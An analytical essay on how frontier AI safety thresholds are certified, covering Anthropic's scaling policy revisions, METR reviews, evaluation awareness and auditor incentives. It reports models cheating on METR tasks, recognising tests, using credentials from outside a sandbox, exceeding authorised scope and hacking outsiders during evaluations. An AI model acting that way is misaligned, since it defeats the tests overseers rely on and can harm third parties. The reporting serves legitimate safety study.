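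Anthropic has also tried to get ahead of attackers by building an automated system for finding jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company compared the system with the combined efforts of the people in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding jailbreaks, and considers its goal of matching or beating them complete. This is the sort of advantage Barnett and Thiergart ask for, at least over the public. When it set the goal, Anthropic wrote that it may need to stop attackers more sophisticated than its existing methods could simulate, and beating a group of bounty hunters doesn't establish that the system could beat a government.

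### Autonomy and AI research

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, measures how well models work on their own by estimating a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimates differ because the model cheated on some tasks, passing them without doing the work as intended, and METR scored these attempts in different ways. The lowest estimate counts them as failures and the highest as successes.

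The lowest figure is the safest description of what the model demonstrated, but the model may be able to do more, because a model that cheats on a task might also be able to do it properly. If a rule set a limit of 40 hours, a certifier could use the same test results to place GPT-5.6 Sol above or below it.

AI development crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Anthropic's policy illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, two such years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity might not double the pace of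 progress.

Early in 2026, Anthropic's main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research was a survey of 16 employees. It had run out of useful tests because its models already did too well on most of them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February report, criticizes the survey. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

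Five of the 16 respondents at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but said that following up only the worrying answers could bias the results. Anthropic had also told respondents that it would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out, and had labelled the key table as being about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a no even though that person had never directly answered the question.

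METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The rule-out was probably right, but the survey couldn't support it. METR also noted that ruling out full automation was not enough, because AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction.

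By the summer the question had become a much closer call. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the report, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

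METR also ran its own investigation, using unpublished data and interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR believed that AI caused most of the acceleration. In informal polls and interviews, employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI.

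A threshold of two falls well inside that interval. More benchmark scores might narrow it, but the policy also requires a comparison with how fast progress would have been without much help from AI, which nobody can observe. METR adds in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes the work harder for others to check.

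On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, cites the company's stock-market filing, which bases the decision on expectations for later models and the company's general pace of progress rather than on anything observed in its existing models. A day earlier, the Mythos 5.2 system card had put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both can be true, because the system card assesses a single model and the declaration concerns the direction of the company's research. Thezvi thinks METR's findings left Anthropic no basis for saying with confidence that the model was not accelerating progress enough to meet the threshold.

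The policy sensibly allows a decision based on expectation, since benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, and a company that waits for proof will act late. But outsiders need to see a forecast to check it, and Anthropic's redactions include the forecasts for future models.

### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels for hacking, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

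According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with the model if that work did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI declared the model Critical.

OpenAI's evidence could support the modest claim that it "cannot rule out" the capability, and OpenAI acted on that claim without waiting for proof. Further testing could easily confirm the capability, since a few successful attacks in a test environment would be enough. But testing could hardly rule it out, because OpenAI would have had to show that nobody could get the model to succeed with better tools or more time.

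Declaring a model Critical settles what it can do, but the developer then has to show that its safeguards will hold. On this point, Anthropic carefully wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, reporting the result of its search without guaranteeing that others won't find one.

Software security has the same asymmetry. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws in Anthropic's testing, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic also relayed an unnamed security firm's report that every other frontier model the firm had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. If the firm had used only those other models, it might have thought some of that code was free of bugs.

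### Alignment and tests that models recognise

A model's *alignment* is how well its aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. One of the eight main claims in its own argument, published in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that shows up in most situations is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to cause trouble, a review of how it trained the current models, and the results of alignment tests. It argues that each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

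The four reasons are each modest. Together they could make a strong case if they were independent, but they may not be. If models behave well in tests because they recognise them as tests, the good record of earlier models and the good results of the current one could both be misleading. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

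*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 test scenarios without misbehaving. By the formula for clean tests, a certifier could put its failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if the model recognised 900 of the scenarios and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 100 count as evidence, and the limit rises to 3%. If it recognised all 1,000, the tests set no limit. The certifier can't rely on the model's output to count the recognised scenarios, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

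A model's apparent awareness of being tested has already stopped one outside evaluation from reaching a conclusion. In January 2026, Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's system card, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in an evaluation. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it believed it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, for which there wasn't time.

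The problem seems to be getting worse. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching.

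Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to contain them. Most tasks were impossible to complete without breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This may be a real improvement in behaviour, but Mythos 5.2 is also one of the two models most likely to express suspicion that they are being tested, so some of the drop could come from better recognition of tests. Besides these scenarios, Anthropic draws on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testing and research into the models' internal workings.

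A clean evaluation result can still be informative when a model suspects it is being tested, because the model may act as it would elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems are not gaming their tasks to serve a very long-term goal. That claim is narrower than saying the systems are aligned, and much easier to support.

Tests can still refute a safety claim, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Repeated failures were enough to reject the claim that the model stays within the limits its users set, though testing could never have confirmed that claim for every task the model will ever do.

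Evaluation awareness does much less to weaken a failed test than a clean one. If a model oversteps its limits even when it may suspect that people are watching, there is little reason to expect better when it thinks they are not. (There is an exception. A model might take a scenario for a harmless game and do things in it that it would not do in real life. Developers have an obvious motive to prefer this explanation, so a certifier should want evidence for it.)

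Failures during tests can also cause real harm. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", saying that disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Its prepared alignment tests had not previously given it enough reason to raise the estimate.

### Security against theft

Anyone who steals a model's weights can remove the safeguards and spend as long as they like on elicitation, so most of the evidence about misuse depends on the assumption that nobody will steal the weights. RAND defines five security levels, ranked by the attackers each should stop.

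| Security level | Attackers that it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

For Level 4, RAND envisioned an attack by roughly a hundred skilled people working for a year with $10 million. For Level 5, it envisioned about a thousand people working for several years with up to $1 billion, using access and infrastructure that a state has built up over decades. No developer can currently meet Level 5, because none can keep out attackers with those resources.

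Anthropic's policy doesn't name Level 5. For novel weapons and automated research, the April version recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", adjusted for the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. The required level therefore depends partly on politics. If two rival states joined such a regime, neither would count as a threat to the other's models, and the same data centre could go from failing to passing with no change in its security.

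The policy also recommends that once AI can automate research, even insiders with the highest level of access, including the company's chief executive, should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. This is much stricter than the standard Anthropic applied in May 2025, which did not cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic itself promises research projects towards "unprecedented levels of security" but does not guarantee a result.

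A determined developer may be able to reach Level 4, but verifying it would be very hard. A company can hire a dozen experts to spend a month trying to break in. If they succeed, the system falls short of Level 4, but if they fail, the certifier learns only how the system holds up against an attacker with roughly one hundredth of the resources in the threshold. A Level 4 attacker would also have tools that the experts have never seen.

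### Limits expressed as numbers

Nearly all the thresholds so far use words such as "significantly" and "strong". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%, so higher scores were possible, but it would still have scored only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk.

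The scores measure the companies' written policies, not their practices, and some of the policies have changed since. The finding about risk tolerance still matters for certification because a threshold can be unverifiable for two reasons. The evidence may be too weak, or the threshold may be too vague for anyone to know what evidence would count, which more testing doesn't fix.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, partly fixes this. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and explain how they will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, under-elicitation in tests and the chance that people will get around the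 safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, they may not go ahead. But the Code doesn't say how large an acceptable risk is, so each company proposes its own limit. An auditor can check that the tiers exist and that the company followed its own procedure, but can't check the company's limit against a common standard.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested, by comparison with the limits for nuclear power, that the risk of human extinction from AI should be no more than about one in 100 million a year. This limit is precise and reasonable to want, but no one can run the experiment to test whether a system meets it. Any estimate would come from an argument, and the argument might be wrong. In the example from Ord and colleagues, the chance of a flawed argument alone contributed a risk of one in a million, a hundred times Russell's limit.

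Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies first set a risk threshold, use it to help decide which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then base decisions mainly on those capabilities. A risk threshold might be, for example, that a model must not raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold, because it concerns the harm itself, but much harder to evaluate reliably.

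For instance, if a company estimates that a model able to carry out a particular kind of attack unaided would push the risk over the limit, it can test for that attack. A successful attack would show that the model is over the threshold. After a failed attack, the certifier still wouldn't know whether the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to elicit it, and the estimate linking the attack to the risk would also be uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should play a more direct part if they become more reliable, and that regulators, not companies, are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the limits.

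## Why a requirement nobody can prove invites overstatement

No matter who sets a safety threshold, someone has to state that a particular system meets it. If no evidence can confirm that statement, it will usually be hard to disprove too, which affects what people are willing to sign.

A simple model with made-up numbers can illustrate the incentive. A developer gains B if it attests that its system meets a requirement, for example because it can then release the system. It believes with probability *u* that the system does not meet the requirement. If the attestation is false, the developer expects someone to expose it with probability *q*, and exposure costs L. A developer that cares about nothing else will attest when

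B > u × q × L.

Suppose B = 100, L = 1,000 and u = 0.3. The expected loss is 300*q*, so the developer holds back only if *q* is above one third. *q* might be well above that for a claim about a car's fuel consumption, since anyone can buy the car and measure it. For an unverifiable claim, *q* might be near 0.05, which makes the expected loss about 15, against a gain of 100.

At that level, a developer signs regardless of what it believes about its system. Even if it is sure that the system falls short (u = 1), it expects to lose only 50. A reader therefore learns nothing from the signature. Penalties alone would deter the developer with u = 0.3 only if L exceeded about 6,700.

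B is larger for a developer that must halt a project if it admits to missing a threshold than for one that must only write a report. Once B is above 300 in this example, the developer would attest even if a false claim were certain to be exposed, because it still thinks there is a 70% chance that the claim is true. Harsher consequences for missing a threshold can therefore make statements about the threshold less trustworthy.

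A false safety claim is unlikely to be exposed, because the failure may not happen, or may not happen soon enough. Few people would call a 1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe negligible, but a model with that risk has a 99% chance of not contributing to one in its first year. By then the developer may well have replaced the model.

A false claim about testing is much easier to expose. Suppose the developer writes that outside specialists spent two weeks attacking the model's safeguards and failed. If they spent only three days, or if one of them succeeded, logs, invoices and the specialists' own testimony can show that the claim is false. The developer also knows whether this claim is true, so *u* = 1 when it considers lying about its tests. Any *q* above 0.1 is then enough to deter it, and with several witnesses *q* might be one half.

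The model leaves out a lot, including conscience and employees who would resign. It also treats *u* as fixed, although a developer partly controls it by deciding how hard to look for problems. People who want to release an AI model can come to believe sincerely that it is safe, and a penalty for lying won't do much to prevent that.

### Overstating without lying

A developer can overstate its case without writing anything false. Most of the examples here come from Anthropic, largely because it publishes much of its reasoning and many of its policy changes. The examples don't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

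When the evidence is ambiguous, a developer can choose not to declare that it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had that option in August 2026, when it placed its July models below the threshold for automated research. METR thought the models might already have crossed it, though Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought they probably had not. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that even after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR could say only that progress in October was between 1.3 and 3 times as fast as a year earlier. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) In November, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' report and thought the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

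Anthropic's judgement in August was defensible, but with evidence like this, a judgement of "not crossed" can stay defensible for months after it has stopped being true. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing of 26 October, as Zinner recounts, that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after the fact. A week later it added that this had already happened.

Weak elicitation produces test results that are true but uninformative. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on one attempt in ten, a test with a single attempt will miss the ability 90% of the time, while a test with twenty attempts will miss it only 12% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2024 review that it had left repeated attempts out of some tests. It also disclosed that, in one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold "scaling buffer" its policy called for, a margin for the growth of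 models between tests. Its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence anyway, so it relied on rough predictions and thought the risk minimal.

A developer can also narrow the scope of a claim. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stronger safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy and recorded the change in its public changelog. The earlier footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that its security had to stop. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic could then truthfully say that it met its security standard without having to stop a skilled employee, but someone who remembered the older wording would read more into the statement. Holden Karnofsky, who later led a rewrite of the policy, wrote that people had interpreted the standard differently,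 and that keeping out sophisticated employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available.

The terms of a requirement can also change. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, which at the time meant fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Two weeks later, as GovAI describes, Anthropic had replaced that threshold and the next one up with a single threshold, for a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

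Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, clarified that this meant progress in overall capabilities, compared with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Under the July version, progress also had to be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress the company had seen without such help. Suppose the expected pace is 10 points a year on some index, and the fastest earlier stretch ran at 14. A developer would reach the April threshold at 20 points a year and the July threshold at 28. The second comparison is reasonable, because without it a lucky stretch could look like automation. Still, "below the threshold" was less reassuring in July than in April, and much less reassuring than in early February.

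Probably the easiest mistake to make sincerely is to treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that, nine months after Anthropic adopted the stronger safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk from known biological weapons was high. This was true, but Anthropic had adopted the safeguards because it could not make a good case that the risk was low either. A developer that reported only the lack of evidence of high risk would mislead its readers.

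thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that includes what may be a real case. After incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back. A faulty test set-up may well explain how the models could reach outside systems, but it doesn't show that there is nothing wrong with their goals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's list with one of his own, of costly things the company had done for safety, such as delaying the release of Mythos and filtering biology requests very aggressively.

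### Reviewers and their clients

An outside certifier doesn't gain from a model's release, so it should be less tempted than the developer to overstate the model's safety. But it may gain from keeping the developer as a client. If developers can choose their certifier, they have a reason to choose a lenient one, and when nobody can verify that a model meets the requirement, a lenient certifier runs little risk of being proved wrong. A strict certifier loses work and can't show that its refusals were correct.

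Competition could lead to overstatement even if every certifier were honest. Suppose each of five certifiers has a 20% chance of passing a certain unsafe system by mistake. A developer that asks all five and publishes the most favourable answer raises its chance of getting a certificate from 20% to 67%, if the certifiers' mistakes are independent. In practice they would see much the same evidence and make some of the same mistakes, so the increase would be smaller.

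Frontier AI has few outside reviewers so far, and the clearest pressure on them comes from their terms of work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review for METR and redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor edits after its comments but kept all their conclusions. There is no sign that the veto influenced this review. But if clients generally have a veto, the public will see only the reviews that clients could accept.

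METR got better terms for its November investigation, which let it disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. This helped a lot, because readers could at least learn that most of the best evidence was absent.

Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic's employees move in the same social circles as many people at the nonprofits that could review it, and might become major donors to those nonprofits. He also worried that if a respected reviewer judged the company unfairly, it would struggle to defend itself without revealing confidential details. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to approve its choice of reviewers. Managers who want to release a model now have less direct control over the choice, but Anthropic still picks the reviewers,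 and the Trust is part of its governance.

### How Anthropic came to rewrite its policy

The history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows these pressures unusually well, because Karnofsky has described them from the inside.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI, it was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, and eleven others had followed by early 2026. The policy set out a series of rising AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each pairing a level of capability with the safeguards it required. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to provide those safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a public promise not to train or release models able to cause a catastrophe until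 safeguards had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

Anthropic's policy always had an escape clause. At first it applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely to be imminent. The second version, from October 2024, broadened the clause so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

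Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He thinks the lower part of the ladder worked. Anthropic's researchers prioritised classifiers that block jailbreaks largely because the policy put pressure on them. Deploying the classifiers then required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. Someone had to build them into the products, keep them cheap and fast to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, decide who should get exemptions, and make sure that partners selling the models ran them too. People made time for this because everyone knew the company had publicly committed to it. Karnofsky isn't sure that jailbreaks on this one subject deserved so much effort, but he doubts that Anthropic would have got as far without something like the policy.

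He is less positive about its effect on security. It led Anthropic to build up its security staff and to limit how fast data could leave its network, which makes it harder to steal a large model. But he worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

The urgency that had driven the earlier work did not carry over to the higher levels. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next major thresholds within two years. Most people understood that the company would then have to protect its models against state-backed thieves, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. RAND's Security Level 5, which no developer can currently meet, illustrates the difficulty. Staff could either gamble on long shots or improve security step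 by step and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

Karnofsky also saw an effect on how Anthropic assessed risk. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down on its own. This could greatly damage the company and, in his view, do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards would be strong enough in time. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

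In the model's terms, the policy had made B very large while *q* stayed low. Karnofsky had been pushing to change the policy for about a year and this account supports his case, so he isn't a neutral witness. But it is an awkward admission for an employee, because it casts some doubt on every rule-out Anthropic published under the old policy. I give it a fair amount of weight for that reason, but it is one person's account of what the pressure felt like, and outsiders can't measure how much difference the pressure made.

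The pressure arose because the evidence about risk was inconclusive. When the first policies appeared, Karnofsky imagined that a company would at some point see its models become clearly dangerous, say so, and persuade governments to act. Instead he found a wide grey zone in which a company can't show that the risk is low and can't convince anyone else that it is high. He expects this zone to last a long time, and thinks a company that paused alone during it would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm.

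Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and did away with the ladder. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause and turned its most demanding safeguards, including security at RAND's Level 4, into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept the protections it already had. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

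Two new kinds of document replaced the old commitments. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic describes the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it is going ahead. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets public goals that are meant to be ambitious but achievable and that it calls "not hard commitments". Karnofsky thinks it is easier to be honest in a Risk Report than in a safety case, because the writer of a safety case has to conclude that the system meets a standard, while someone writing a Risk Report can conclude that the risk is high without automatically stopping the company's work.

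The current version, 3.4, dates from July 2026 and has the same structure. Since April, Anthropic has also stated explicitly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough.

The new policy had its first big test in November, when Anthropic declared that it had reached the threshold for automated AI research. Under the old policy, a declaration at the highest level could have forced a pause. Under the new one, Anthropic must do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematically check its models' alignment and produce externally reviewed reports on all of this. Anthropic made the declaration without waiting for proof, as one would expect from Karnofsky's account once declaring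 had less severe consequences.

There are other possible explanations, though. METR had published its findings five days earlier. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, with trading due to begin on 19 November, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Anthropic made the declaration in a filing for investors, who can sue over misleading statements, so both *q* and L were probably higher than for most claims about AI safety. Zinner looked for a separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom and on its policy page and found none.

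### Broken promise or honest correction

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this makes it harder for anyone to trust a developer's commitments in future. He cites Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company, and that some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. One senior employee, Evan Hubinger, had publicly scolded a sceptic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger maintains that he was describing where the lines were, and was not promising that Anthropic would never move them.

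Anthropic had always reserved the right, in the policy's footnotes, to revise it. GovAI therefore considers the pause commitment to have been conditional from the start, but adds that Anthropic let people believe otherwise. The old policy may itself have overstated how firmly the company was committed to pausing.

Hardly anyone in the dispute thinks Anthropic should have paused merely because it had said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thinks it should still answer for the broken promise. He also thinks Anthropic should stop building more powerful models, for other reasons. Thezvi gives the company credit for announcing the change before it had to either pause or break its commitment.

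The case for strict thresholds doesn't depend on what Anthropic promised. A developer that can't show its model is safe is asking everyone else to bear a risk of unknown size, and on this view the burden of proof should fall on the developer. Thezvi finds some merit in the related argument that imposing a material risk of extinction on the planet is simply wrong, whatever one's competitors are doing. A pause would also be a credible signal, because a developer gives up a lot by pausing. GovAI doubts that a developer would cause as much alarm by reporting that the risk is unacceptable and then defending the release anyway.

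Opponents of strict thresholds reply that these thresholds often produce compliance in letter only. Karnofsky writes that people who have to implement a safeguard they find unreasonable tend to aim for whatever will technically satisfy the rule. Anthropic faced a small version of this problem in 2024, when it finished one round of tests three days after its deadline because its staff wanted to improve their elicitation. Meeting the deadline would have satisfied the rule but made the tests worse. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

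Some defenders go further. The researcher davidad, whom thezvi quotes, thinks voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, but that in 2026 racing gives most people alive today the best chance. Sam Bowman of Anthropic endorsed one part of this view, that such an agreement is no longer plausible, and said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like.

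The jailbreak classifiers support both sides. They show that a strict requirement can get a company to do work it would otherwise have put off, but they were also something Anthropic's engineers could build. Where nobody knew how to meet the requirement, it seems to have put pressure on the risk assessment instead. Karnofsky concludes that goals should be achievable. That is sensible advice for getting work done, but it leaves open what a developer should do if the risk calls for more protection than anyone can provide.

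It is also too early to know whether softer goals will motivate people equally well. Anthropic completed one such goal, the automated search for jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of its target date. It had only "moderate confidence" of success when it set the goal, so this was a real achievement. But we should expect a company that chooses its own goals, and chooses achievable ones, to meet many of them.

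GovAI at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive. It saw three options for Anthropic. The company could keep its commitment to pause and follow through, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and later use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. GovAI preferred the last option, and valued the new reports and goals for their transparency. But it also thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. GovAI also thought Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation if it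 believes no company can solve the problem alone.

A law that applied strict thresholds to every developer would address the worry about falling behind. It would not by itself relieve the pressure Karnofsky described and could easily make it worse, because a developer that loses market access for missing a threshold has even more to gain from an attestation nobody can check.

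## What audits, ratings and safety cases reveal about overstated claims

People in other industries have signed safety and quality claims under similar pressure, and the truth sometimes emerged later. Four examples went wrong for different reasons: pollution audits in India, American defence contractors' statements about their computer security, credit ratings of mortgage securities, and the safety case for a British military aircraft.

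A false claim is a deliberate falsehood if the signer knows that it is false, or that nobody took the measurement behind it. It is a motivated judgement if the signer believes it, but a stake in the answer influenced where they looked or how they weighed what they found. It is an honest error if the signer would have got it wrong with nothing at stake. It is rarely possible to tell which of these happened from a single false certificate. One way to find out is to change what the signers stand to gain and see whether their answers change, because honest errors should stay the same.

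### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran this kind of test with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visited the plant in three seasons, measured its air and water pollution and sent a report to the regulator.

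Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work, although the rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could stay with a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some readings.

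The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the ordinary arrangement. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per plant.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days later. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
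4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the ordinary arrangement. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

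The legal limit for particulates (smoke and dust) was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

The back-checks did not cluster just inside the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if the cluster came from plants spending only as much on pollution control as the law demands. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor has no reason to make a clean client look dirtier, so it seems more likely that auditors never took the measurements and wrote down numbers that would not attract attention.

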